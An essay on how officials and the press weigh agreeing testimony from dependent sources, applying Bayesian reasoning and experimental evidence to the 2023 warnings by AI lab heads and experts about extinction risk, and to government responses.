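A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. If an executive would issue a warning against the company's interest in 40% of cases in which the danger was real and 5% of cases in which it was not, the ratio is 8. That one warning would raise the senator's estimate from 5% to 30%, more than four ordinary warnings with a ρ of 0.5 would. Not every warning from an AI company is against its interest, since some might bring regulation that suits it. Disclosing a dangerous failure of its own model is a clearer example of a company speaking against its interest. Reassurance from a company that sells AI usually doesn't deserve extra weight.

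Dissent from a cluster is also unusually informative, particularly if speakers feel pressure to conform. Suppose each executive would contradict a popular warning in 20% of cases in which it was false and 2% of cases in which it was true. One executive's dissent would then lower the odds that the warning is true by a factor of ten, while his agreement would raise them by a factor of only about 1.2.

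Dissent can also strengthen the majority's case. In the earlier example, where all four executives sometimes rely on one shared report, three warnings and one reassurance have a joint ratio of 9, compared with 6.5 for four warnings. The disagreement shows that the executives were not all repeating the same report, so the three warnings count in full. But dissent from someone who would have opposed whatever the others said gives the listener no new information.

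### When a dependent report is worth more

All the discounts above apply to speakers who agree. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, proved that dependence can make reports more informative when they conflict or when the listener has heard only some of them. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, gave an example with two investigators of a plane crash. Before any report, the chance of sabotage is 50%, and each investigator working alone is wrong 20% of the time. If Bailey reads Campbell's report first, her error rate falls to 10% when Campbell is right and rises to 40% when he is wrong.

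| What the listener has heard | Bailey had read Campbell's report | Bailey had not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage | 84% | 80% |
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell reports none | 60% | 50% |
| Both report sabotage | 90% | 94% |

On its own, Bailey's report is worth more if she has read Campbell's, because it then contains some of his evidence. If the two disagree, she has rejected his reasons after seeing them, which she is less likely to do if he is right. Independent reports are worth more only when the two investigators agree. The example depends on the assumed error rates, and Pilditch and colleagues say that how to set these rates is an open question. An investigator who simply deferred would gain much less from reading a colleague's report.

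They also asked 200 people in the United States to estimate how Bailey's error rate would change, and then say which arrangement gave more support for sabotage. For the first two rows of the table, only 34% and 36% chose the answer that followed from their own estimates, about what guessing among the three options would produce. Participants tended to prefer independence even where it gave less support. A policymaker who has learned to distrust overlap might make the same mistake and discount an executive who has read all his rivals' warnings and still disagrees.

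Agreement based on shared evidence is also worth more than agreement based on copying. In Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), *The problem of dependency*, two friends predict a storm. Each has read a weather report that is right 80% of the time, and each passes it on correctly 80% of the time. A listener who starts at 50% should raise her estimate to 68% after hearing from one friend. After hearing from the second, she should raise it to 82% if they read different reports and 76% if they read the same one. When they share a report, the second friend helps confirm what it said, but no number of friends could take her past 80%, because the report is only that reliable. Similarly, when several lab heads cite one study, it is more likely that they have read it correctly, but the study is no more reliable.

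Pilditch and colleagues found no such answer for a listener who hears only from Danny, who has talked to both friends. To weigh what he says, she would need to know how well he allowed for the overlap, and she cannot work that out with the standard method of calculation. A listener is in the same position with Jack Clark's remark that everyone at the frontier agrees on outside testing.

### Whether the number of believers counts

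Philosophers have debated the same problem by asking whether a novice should side with the majority when experts disagree. Goldman (2001) argued in *Experts* that the number of experts on each side is often a poor guide, and that if several people's opinions depend entirely on one another, the novice should count only one of them. Thomas Kelly wrote in 2010 that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

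Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Coady still thought the principle pointed to something important, which he explained using economists' work on information cascades. He ended with a qualified defence of siding with the greater number of experts.

Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that dependent opinions usually add some support. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her objection with an exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checks the answer before copying it, his agreement adds some support. If he only considers whether Beth is reliable, his agreement is still some evidence that she is. If he copies blindly, Lackey says, he is not Beth's equal as a reasoner, so we can ignore his agreement without a special rule about dependence.

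Barnett still thinks a rule is necessary, and gives the example of judging a chicken's sex. Dawn uses one method, which is right 90% of the time, and says the chicken is female. Millions of people use another method, also right 90% of the time, and say it is male. Nobody misapplies either method. All these people are equally rational and accurate, and none has copied anyone, yet an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely.

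Barnett asks whether the onlooker could have predicted the agreement. If she could have been certain that Chad would give the same answer as Beth, Chad's answer adds nothing. Blind copying fails this test, as do the millions of chicken-sexers after the first, but Chad's agreement passes if he might have corrected Beth's answer. Barnett can thus accept Lackey's observation that checking counts and still explain why blind agreement does not.

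An opinion can be unpredictable and still add no evidence, however. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he gives the opposite answer. Nobody can be sure what he will say, but once Beth's answer is known, his shows only whether he rolled a six. An executive who chose whether to endorse a rival's warning or stay silent based on his company's share price that week would be equally uninformative.

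Under this account, how much to discount the executives' agreement depends partly on what the listener had reason to expect from them. A reporter who has covered the AI companies for years might have expected their heads to agree whether or not the danger was real, so their agreement should barely change her mind. A senator who had good reason to expect the rivals to say what their own evidence showed should change hers more.

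## Do officials make the same mistake, and how would it show?

No published experiment appears to have given legislators, civil servants or intelligence analysts correlated signals and measured how they handled the overlap. Students in Bonn and readers online double-counted such signals, and *Majority rules*, a review of research on how people combine opinions, lists several more experiments with the same result. Applying these findings to officials is an inference, but research on how officials respond to evidence in general helps in judging how safe it is.

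### How far new findings move officials

Officials do listen to experts. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, presented state and local policymakers across the United States with established expert findings on three policy debates. The officials moved toward the evidence whether it suited Republicans or Democrats. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and colleagues describe an experiment on 232 elected local officials, including mayors and school board members. Strong evidence, which came from several large studies, raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, which came from single small studies or anecdotes, barely moved it. The officials may therefore have responded to the number of studies, their quality or both.

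Double-counting leads people to change their beliefs too much. These two experiments could not test for that because they had no correct answer to compare with. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) could calculate one. They recruited 400 people, mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. Another 40% were practitioners, mostly staff of the development banks and aid agencies, and the rest were researchers.

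Participants considered a hypothetical aid programme, such as school meals, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school. They assigned probabilities to its possible effects on enrolment, saw the results of two hypothetical studies, and then gave their probabilities again. One of the results was 2 percentage points above or below what the participant had expected. Some participants also saw confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is, which were narrow for some and wide for others.

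People changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and they paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. Together, these errors could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a person who reasoned correctly from the same starting point would. They also became too confident, with a 95% confidence range 31% narrower than it should have been. Someone reasoning correctly would need about twice as much evidence to reach a range that narrow (1 ÷ 0.69² = 2.1).

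That looks like double-counting, but it had a different cause. Vivalt and Coville note that their participants "do not view correlated data repeatedly", and they attribute the errors to optimism and neglect of the confidence intervals. The finding still matters here because overlap between sources makes the combined evidence less precise. People who pay too little attention to a confidence interval they are shown seem unlikely to adjust for a loss of precision that nobody has calculated.

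Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. The three groups did not differ significantly in how they updated their beliefs, but with only about 80 policymakers, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It found no evidence that holding office protects people from such errors.

If officials also favour good news about AI, four reassurances would move them more than four equally informative warnings. But it is hard to say what counts as good news, since a senator who had already drafted an AI safety bill might welcome a warning.

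### One study or five

*Learning about Cumulative Learning*, by Nellis, Dunning and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether officials count sources correctly. The experiment took place at a one-day "evidence summit" in Washington. Of the 55 participants, 21% worked for the government and just over half for non-profits. The topic was whether voters change their behaviour when they learn, just before an election, how well their politicians have performed. Six teams had tested this in five countries and found little or no effect.

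Each participant tried to predict the result of one of the six studies. Between predictions, they heard four presentations in random order. One gave the result of another of the six studies, and one gave a meta-analysis that pooled the five studies they weren't predicting. One described an outside study from Brazil that had found a large effect, and one contained no relevant results.

The meta-analysis changed answers significantly on four of six measures compared with the uninformative talk, while the single study did so on none. But when Nellis and colleagues compared the two directly, the difference was significant only for how participants would divide $1 million among three programmes. Each comparison used fewer than 50 answers, so the experiment could have missed real differences.

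The participants seem to have given five studies somewhat more weight than one, which was right because separate teams ran them. No participant heard the same study five times, so the experiment cannot show whether repetition would have had as much effect.

The summit also provides some evidence against the idea that agreement makes officials overconfident. The share of participants who correctly predicted no significant effect on votes rose from 27% to 71% over the session. Their average confidence in that prediction rose from 0.97 to 1.11 on a scale from 0 to 2, which was not a significant change.

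### Advice from experts and interest groups

*The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (Vivalt, 2025), a set of slides, summarises an experiment in which 156 policy professionals chose between programmes that differed in estimated impact, quality of evidence and whether a local expert recommended them. Policymakers would give up about 5 percentage points of estimated impact for the expert's recommendation, but only about 1 point for a confidence interval a tenth as wide. Both figures are imprecise, and the second is not distinguishable from zero. Practitioners, by contrast, valued the narrower interval more than the recommendation. Policymakers may therefore give one expert's recommendation a lot of weight, but the experiment did not include a second expert who repeated the first one's advice.

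AI executives have commercial interests, so a closer parallel is how politicians treat lobbyists. *Unreliable yet influential?* surveyed about 300 Chilean politicians, from local councillors to members of Congress. On a seven-point scale, their trust in interest groups averaged 4.3, compared with 5.5 for an academic and a government agency. Each politician then read three short policy proposals that listed benefits and costs, with the source of the costs varied at random. The source made no significant difference to how they rated any of the proposals. For example, they rated a housing proposal 5.5 out of 10 when an academic criticised it and 5.4 when an invented housing association made the same criticism.

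Cruz concludes that politicians' distrust of interest groups does not make the groups' information less influential. But every participant read the criticism, so the experiment cannot show whether it influenced anyone. If the politicians ignored it, the source of the criticism could not have mattered. Cruz acknowledges that the messages may have been too weak, and suggests that future experiments try repeated exposure and endorsements from several sources that agree. Officials face both conditions when several AI executives voice the same view at about the same time.

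### Intelligence analysts and the case of Iraq

Intelligence agencies have warned their staff about correlation neglect for decades. In *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter written for CIA analysts, Richards Heuer explained that consistent information may be "highly correlated or redundant", so that many reports are no more informative than one. His warning was advice, and doesn't show that analysts make this mistake.

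The experiments on analysts have tested skills other than noticing when reports share a source. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, most of the Dutch analysts tested considered evidence both for and against each hypothesis and responded to how credible it was. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, found that brief training made the probability judgments of 43 analysts more coherent. Analysts may be more careful than most people, but someone who judges the credibility of each report well can still count the same source twice.

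American intelligence agencies did something similar before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The presidential commission that investigated their failure reported in *Case Study: Iraq* that virtually all their information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also found that the "daily drumbeat" of reports in the president's intelligence briefings gave "an impression of confirming evidence" even when all the reports came from the same source.

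The commission drew this conclusion from the documents and did not measure what the president and his advisers believed. The case therefore shows that repeated reports from one source can look like corroboration to the top of a government, but it doesn't show how much they changed anyone's mind. Double-counting was also only one of the causes. The commission found that CIA analysts had relied too much on Curveball partly because his stories matched what they already believed.

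### From students to senators

The laboratory results should carry over fairly well to officials if they generally respond to experiments as other people do. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and on ordinary people. The two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 (11.7%).

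That support is weaker than it seems. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that few of the experiments significantly affected anyone. If neither elites nor the public respond to an experiment, the two groups will seem to respond alike. Elites did respond in 30 cases, and in 19 of those their response differed from the public's. Thirty cases are too few to settle the matter, and a difference could mean that elites make smaller errors or larger ones.

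Heuer describes an experiment in which expertise helped only partly. Researchers showed car mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with three of its seven main branches missing. The mechanics should have moved all the missing cases into the category "other problems", but they moved only about half. Non-mechanics did much worse. Officials with expert staff may likewise notice some of what executives leave out about their sources and miss the rest.

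In *Correlation Neglect on Social Media*, Huang, Jiang and Lu (2025) exposed Chinese college students to redundant negative posts about civil service jobs outside the laboratory. The students' views of the jobs worsened by 0.16 standard deviations, and they were 11% less likely than the control group to register for the civil service exams. Redundant messages can therefore affect important decisions, though the participants were only potential officials.

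### What a public record can show

Outsiders have to rely on speeches, hearings, bills and press reports to judge whether officials double-counted the executives' agreement. If officials did, four signs should appear in these records. Officials would cite the number or unanimity of the executives as their reason. Nobody would ask whether the statements shared a source. Officials would give a statement more weight when it was repeated. They would also reverse their positions when the executives did, even without new technical evidence.

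Three other things could produce some or all of these marks. The executives may have independent evidence that points the same way, in which case officials are right to count each opinion separately. Officials may think a catastrophe is unlikely but too terrible to risk. Or politicians may have already made up their minds and be quoting whoever agrees with them.

High stakes can justify strong action on weak evidence. If a precaution would reliably prevent a catastrophe, it is worth taking when the probability of the catastrophe is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. A rule that costs a thousandth of the loss is worth having at any probability above 0.1%. The senator in the earlier example starts at 5% and hears warnings from four executives whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The warnings should raise her estimate to 23%, and double-counting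 raises it to 81%. She should support the rule at either probability, so her support doesn't show how she weighed the warnings.

Four reassurances, by contrast, should lower her estimate to 0.9%, which still justifies the rule, but double-counting them lowers it to 0.07%, which does not. If a measure is so costly that it is worthwhile only above 50%, she would decide wrongly only by double-counting warnings. So the mistake would show most clearly when officials adopt very costly measures after warnings or drop cheap precautions after reassurances.

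### Counting executives

An official's claim that the heads of all the leading companies agree on a bill is the most direct sign of overweighting their agreement, but people also cite numbers as shorthand. A senator who had seen separate confidential test results from each company might say only that every company agrees, because she could not publish the results. An outsider can test her argument by asking whether it would still hold if only one executive had spoken. "Even a small risk of this is unacceptable" would still hold, but "They can't all be wrong" would not, and it also assumes that the executives' errors are largely unrelated.

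An official who points out that even rival executives agree has considered one reason their views might not be independent, but not whether they have all read the same research.

Politicians who quote whoever suits them will also cite the number of supporters. Nellis and colleagues cite earlier research that found policymakers mostly ignore studies or use them "in selective bits". In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found that staff of the World Bank and the British aid ministry interpreted information in line with their ideology. Dates can help show whether the executives' agreement influenced a legislator. If she introduced a bill before they spoke, she cannot have got the idea from their agreement, though it may have made her more confident in it.

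### The question about sources

An official who wanted to know whether the executives' statements were independent would ask each executive what his company had seen that the others had not, or whether he would have said the same before reading a rival's essay. Officials who don't ask such questions may be treating the statements as independent.

Officials who ask many questions about conflicts of interest at a hearing may still count executives' agreement as independent evidence. People can correct for a source's bias and still double-count shared information, as most of Enke and Zimmermann's participants did.

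However, an official's failure to ask whether the executives' evidence is independent is only weak evidence of the mistake. Committee members may have only a few minutes each, their staff may have asked in private, or they may already know that the companies ran separate tests. An official who thinks a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to act on has little reason to find out whether the true figure is 5% or 20%. A politician who likes the message may prefer not to ask. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments in Policymaking* (Briscese and List, 2024) found that policymakers accepted evidence that a programme did not work, but afterwards wanted fewer experiments.

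Officials' failure to ask whether the executives' views were independent is stronger evidence of this mistake when asking would have been easy, such as when the executives testified side by side or a committee sent them written questions. Even when officials do ask, they may get no answer, or the answer may get lost. Before the Iraq war, some intelligence officials had serious doubts about the informant known as Curveball, but those doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove questionable claims from his speech to the United Nations.

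### Hearing it again

Officials are giving weight to repetition if they become more certain, or support stronger measures, after the same people say the same thing again. The commission on Iraq described one way this can happen unintentionally. When a senior official asked a follow-up question about a daily briefing, the agencies often circulated the answer as another briefing, so one person's curiosity could make a topic seem more important to everyone else. Similarly, a legislator who asks several executives about the same warning may produce a week of headlines without any new information.

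Repeating a warning can be informative. Suppose an executive repeats his warning after a year of further tests. He would do so in 90% of cases if the danger were real and in 60% if it were not, because the tests would sometimes change his mind. His second warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If he repeats it the next morning on another television programme, the ratio is about 1.

Repetition can also affect what officials do without changing what they believe. It puts a subject on the agenda and makes it safer for a cautious politician to act on a view she already held. A stronger sign of double-counting would be an official who went from calling a claim "possible" to calling it "certain" while citing the same evidence each time.

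### Reversals

Suppose the senator who starts at 5% hears four warnings and later four equally strong reassurances. Her estimate returns to 5% whether or not she double-counts. But it would pass 50% in between only if she double-counted, which would lead her to adopt a very costly measure and later abandon it.

Officials can also be right to reverse course when witnesses change their minds. If an engineer withdraws her report of a crack, the town should stop relying on it and ask why she withdrew it. New test results or a record of safe operation would be good reasons, but a change in what the companies wanted from the government would not.

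The high-stakes argument does not explain reversals well, since an official who favours a cheap precaution at a probability of 1% should still favour it when the probability falls from 20% to 5%. Elections often explain reversals, because a legislature can change its position when its members change. The record of a politician who served throughout is therefore more useful than a comparison of laws, though party leaders, donors or fears about the economy may have influenced both that politician and the executives at the same time.

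### Adding up the marks

The four marks are correlated with one another. A politician who quotes whoever suits him may count the executives on his side, avoid awkward questions, repeat himself and change his position when his interests change. Suppose that each mark appears in 80% of cases of double-counting and 40% of other cases. If the marks were independent, finding all four would give a likelihood ratio of 16. If one habit of selective quotation produced all four, the ratio would be only 2.

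How an official treats agreement among executives whose view she dislikes can help distinguish correlation neglect from selective quotation. An official who neglects correlation will count each executive as independent evidence whether they are warning or reassuring, while one who quotes selectively will point out that they share a source or a motive only when she disagrees with them.

A politician who questions only unwelcome agreement may honestly believe that the agreement she likes is independent. In an experiment reported in *Motivated Mislearning*, people received possibly redundant signals about their own IQ test scores. They underestimated how likely it was that identical signals came from the same source, and did so more when the signals were flattering. The difference disappeared when the signals concerned something that did not affect their self-image.

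## Did governments and the press overweight the warnings of 2023?

In 2023, several leaders cited the number of experts warning about AI as a reason to take the warnings seriously. But most of what their governments then did would have made sense even if only one credible expert had warned them. The press made the warnings look more numerous than they were because many outlets ran versions of the same few texts.

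### One sentence and 350 signatures

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists whose research underlies modern AI, were at the top of the list.

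One aim of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was to create common knowledge of "the growing number of experts and public figures" who took such risks seriously. Staff confirmed each signature by email or through personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. These checks show that the signatures were real, but not what each signer knew.

The Center for AI Safety kept its 2023 statement on extinction risk short so that people who disagreed about the dangers or the remedies could still sign, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Signatories did not have to give a probability or a reason, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many informed people thought the risk deserved attention, but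 not of how large they thought it was.

Many of the signers also worked together. Of the first 50 people on the Center's list, 20 worked at companies that build AI, 14 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (including DeepMind). Another 22 were academics, some of them in China, and the other eight included Bill Gates and the congressman Ted Lieu. The academics were not entirely separate from the companies, since Hinton had left Google only that month.

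The list also did not show how many experts the Center had approached. If 350 had signed out of 400 approached, the list would show something close to consensus, but if the Center had approached 5,000, it would show only 7% support. IT Brew (2023) noted that Yann LeCun had not signed. LeCun led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

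### What the lab heads had in common

The three lab heads came from the same small circle. Amodei was a senior colleague of Altman's at OpenAI until late 2020. OpenAI had grown out of worry about AI. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) surveys about 200 British press articles from 2007 to June 2023. OpenAI first appears in them in December 2015, when the *Financial Times* reported that Musk and the investor Peter Thiel were worried about AI and had joined others in announcing a $1 billion project to develop it for everyone's benefit.

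Nerlich found that a few names recurred for years in the British coverage, including the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine much cleverer than people could escape human control. It reportedly impressed Musk so much that he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Altman praised the book in a 2015 blog post, in which he also called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

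So Altman held this view more than seven years before his company released ChatGPT. He would presumably have signed the statement in 2023 whatever OpenAI's latest models had shown, so officials could learn little about those models from his signature. The same may be true of other founders. Some started their companies because they feared what others might build, so their agreement that AI was dangerous is unsurprising.

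Everyone who learned from Bostrom's argument may have picked up any mistakes in it. Given the three lab heads' shared history, their errors are unlikely to be nearly uncorrelated. If the correlation were 0.5, the three of them would be worth 1.5 independent sources.

### Voices from outside the labs

Hinton and Bengio were partly independent sources. Both became much more worried in 2023. Hinton said he had once expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. People usually change their minds in response to something new, so listeners can learn more about recent AI systems from their warnings than from those of someone who has held the same view for a decade. Hinton had also left Google so he could speak freely.

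The two men had nevertheless worked on similar methods for decades and could share blind spots. LeCun had similar training but thought the danger was exaggerated, which suggests that their expertise did not settle the question. His employer stood to gain if the public stayed calm, so his dissent also deserves somewhat less weight.

A survey offered a check on the public statements. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, about a sixth of those invited. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction, at 5%. They answered anonymously, before ChatGPT came out and about nine months before the Center published its statement, so they were not following its signatories or protecting their reputations. Researchers worried about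 AI may have been more likely to reply.

An official who knew of this survey had good reason to think that concern extended well beyond the company heads. The survey also gave her a number for that concern, which the statement did not. The 350 signatures were probably equivalent to far fewer than 350 independent sources, but more than the 1.5 that the three lab heads might amount to.

### What officials said

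In 2023, officials could already show three of the four signs of double-counting by citing how many executives agreed, ignoring the sources those executives shared, and giving weight to repeated warnings. The fourth sign, officials reversing their positions, could appear only after the executives' tone had changed.

The Senate hearing of May 16, two weeks before the statement, is not a clear case of overweighting. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI companies. He was the only head of a frontier lab there, so the senators had no agreement between lab heads to count. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the continued existence of humanity, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Blumenthal seems to have turned a warning about extinction into a more familiar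 one about jobs, and so given it too little weight.

At the same hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. He treated the request as a statement against the companies' own interest, though established companies can benefit from licensing rules that keep out smaller rivals.

Eight days later, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei together. The record of the meeting, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), is a joint statement by Sunak and the companies. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". In the statement, Sunak did not endorse the extinction claim or cite the executives' agreement as a reason for anything. The statement does not show whether he asked what each company had seen for itself, but this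 omission means little because a statement the companies helped to issue was unlikely to include an awkward question.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further on June 12. He said the alarm about AI was "loudest from the developers who designed it" and added, "We must take those warnings seriously" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). He did not ask whether the developers had reached their views independently. But he spent only a few sentences on extinction before saying that generative AI "must not distract us" from the harm digital technology was already doing, and devoted the rest of his remarks to hate and disinformation online.

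Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, more clearly cited the number of people who had warned about AI. In her annual address to the European Parliament on September 13, von der Leyen (2023) told members not to underestimate "the very real threats" from AI. She said that "Hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" had warned of them, then read out the Center's full statement, which was more than three months old. Her only other evidence of the danger was that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, which was also the developers' account.

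Her next proposal, however, suggests that she did not give the list of names too much weight. She wanted an international body on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research for governments. Such a panel would examine the evidence behind experts' opinions, as someone who doubted the value of a list of names would want. She may have used the list as rhetoric while knowing that she needed something better.

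Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, came closest to correlation neglect on the same day, after hosting a closed forum on AI for technology executives and union and civil rights leaders. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, he said he had asked participants whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. He reported that "every single person raised their hands, even though they had diverse views", and concluded that Congress had to try to act. He treated their unanimity as a reason to act and their diversity as evidence that the unanimity was significant.

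But his question was so broad that the answers contained almost no information about the risk of catastrophe. An executive who feared extinction would have raised a hand, but so would one who wanted a single federal law in place of fifty state laws. They were also answering in front of their rivals and dozens of senators, where keeping a hand down would have been conspicuous. If nearly everyone would have raised a hand whether or not AI was dangerous, 20 raised hands were no better evidence of danger than one.

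Schumer already held his opinion before the show of hands. In his opening remarks, he had told the participants that "Government must play a role in requiring these safeguards" (*Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*). The show of hands may have made him surer, or he may simply have been quoting people who agreed with him.

At the second forum, in October, Schumer asked for another show of hands, this time on whether AI innovation would require significant federal funding. Everyone again raised a hand, Beacon Global Strategies reported. The 21 guests included venture capitalists, academics and industry figures, many of whom could expect to benefit from the money. On the Senate floor the next day, Schumer said government involvement was "the consensus among everybody" at the second forum, as it had been at the first (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor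 Remarks*). This suggests that he gave weight to the repetition. The groups had different members, but their results were not independent because he had chosen the guests for both. The day before the first forum, *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (Lazzaro, 2023) criticised the Senate for limiting who took part.

In a speech on October 26, shortly before he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Sunak attributed the extinction sentence to hundreds of leading AI experts, as von der Leyen had done. But he also told the public not to lose sleep over the danger and pointed out that some experts thought it would never arise. He said that the government would not rush to regulate and that the companies should not mark their own homework. An official who neglected correlation entirely would have treated the agreement of hundreds of experts as close to conclusive,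 whereas Sunak reported the dissent and wanted someone other than the companies to do the checking.

None of these leaders appears to have asked in public whether the signatories' opinions had a common source. The omission is understandable in a speech, where nobody expects a discussion of methodology. It is a little more revealing at Schumer's forums, where he had the executives in one room and could have asked what evidence had persuaded each of them.

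### What governments did

| Measure | Legal force | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|
| British taskforce on AI models, £100 million | Public spending | The government announced it in April 2023, before the statement |
| Safety commitments by seven US companies, July 2023 | Voluntary | The seven included Amazon, which had no signatories on May 30 |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Developers had to report safety tests of the most powerful models | It also covered fraud, civil rights and jobs |
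| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None | Governments wanted to coordinate on many risks |
| EU AI Act | Binding | The Commission proposed it in April 2021 |

No government imposed the six-month pause demanded in the March letter, and the table contains nothing like it. A pause would have been expensive, and a government would have needed a high estimate of the danger to justify it.

The measures that governments did adopt needed far less justification. British officials value preventing one death at about £2 million when they appraise road schemes. At that value, the lives of the country's 67 million people are worth about £134 trillion, so a £100 million taskforce would pay for itself if it cut the chance of everyone dying by one in a million. A minister could have approved it after hearing one credible scientist, even if he thought the scientist was probably wrong. Whether the taskforce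 could achieve that reduction is a separate question, which the number of people giving warnings does not help to answer.

The two binding measures are the most plausible exceptions. During 2023, European legislators added to the Act duties for general-purpose AI models, which the original proposal had barely addressed. The warnings may have helped persuade them, though ChatGPT had already made the gap obvious. The American executive order used a law written for wartime production to make companies report on their largest models, which suggests real concern about severe risks. But reporting costs companies little, and it gives officials information that does not depend wholly on executives' public statements.

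Schumer's forums produced less. FedScoop reported that the first one led to no significant voluntary commitments. Participants had been unanimous only on the vaguest part of the subject, and they disagreed about whether a new agency or existing ones should regulate AI.

Several governments also responded by looking for evidence of their own. At Bletchley, Britain launched an institute to test advanced models, and the countries present backed an international scientific report chaired by Bengio. He had signed the statement, so the report was not fully independent of it, but he worked with experts nominated by some 30 governments. Guterres had set up an advisory body on AI shortly before the summit. Its tasks included recommending ways to build scientific consensus, according to UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). Officials would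 have had less reason to commission these reviews if they had mistaken the 350 signatures for 350 separate findings.

### The House of Lords objects

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made the most direct official criticism of the government's response in *Large language models and generative AI*, published on February 2, 2024. The committee considered the extinction claims and thought it almost certain that AI would pose no existential threat within three years, and highly likely that it would pose none within ten.

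The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the government had focused too narrowly on AI safety and should pay more attention to opportunities and to near-term security and social risks. It also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as companies raced to dominate a market worth billions (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). If the committee was right, the executives' warnings in 2023 took up ministers' attention that could have gone to these other issues.

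This does not show that ministers double-counted the executives' warnings. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and he could have had that ambition even if he had heard from only one executive. The committee's warning about capture was also about the companies' motives, and a minister could correct for those and still double-count the warnings.

The committee's forecast also covered only the next three years (Antoniou, 2024, *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*). The Center's statement gave no date, so someone who believed that extinction was a serious possibility within 30 years could accept that forecast and still want governments to prepare. Nevertheless, a legislature that took evidence from many witnesses and publicly disagreed with the lab heads within nine months was not misled by a false consensus.

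### How one statement became many stories

Newspapers and websites repeated the warnings much as the three papers in the dam example print one agency's dispatch. The New York Times reported on May 30 that a group of industry leaders had warned that the technology they were building might "one day pose an existential threat to humanity". MeriTalk, a news site for government technology staff, opened its story about the same statement that day with almost the same sentence.

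Coverage of Sunak's meeting followed the same pattern. The Independent, LBC (*Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears*) and the Jersey Evening Post published the same opening paragraphs, which suggests that all three took them from one news agency. The agency had relied on the joint statement from that one meeting. Someone who saw the story in two of these outlets might have thought that two newsrooms had looked into it.

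Some reports also attributed warnings to people who had only relayed them. UN chief Guterres had told reporters that scientists and experts were comparing AI to nuclear war. The headline of the Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023) attributed the comparison to Guterres himself. Readers could then count him as another authority who had reached that conclusion.

Journalists also added one list of signatories to another. A Bloomberg story that MacDailyNews (2023) reproduced said that the lab heads had joined a "growing chorus of leaders", and mentioned the March letter, which more than 1,100 people had signed. Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, signed both that letter and the May statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were new in May, so the group had grown, but it was smaller than the two totals added together.

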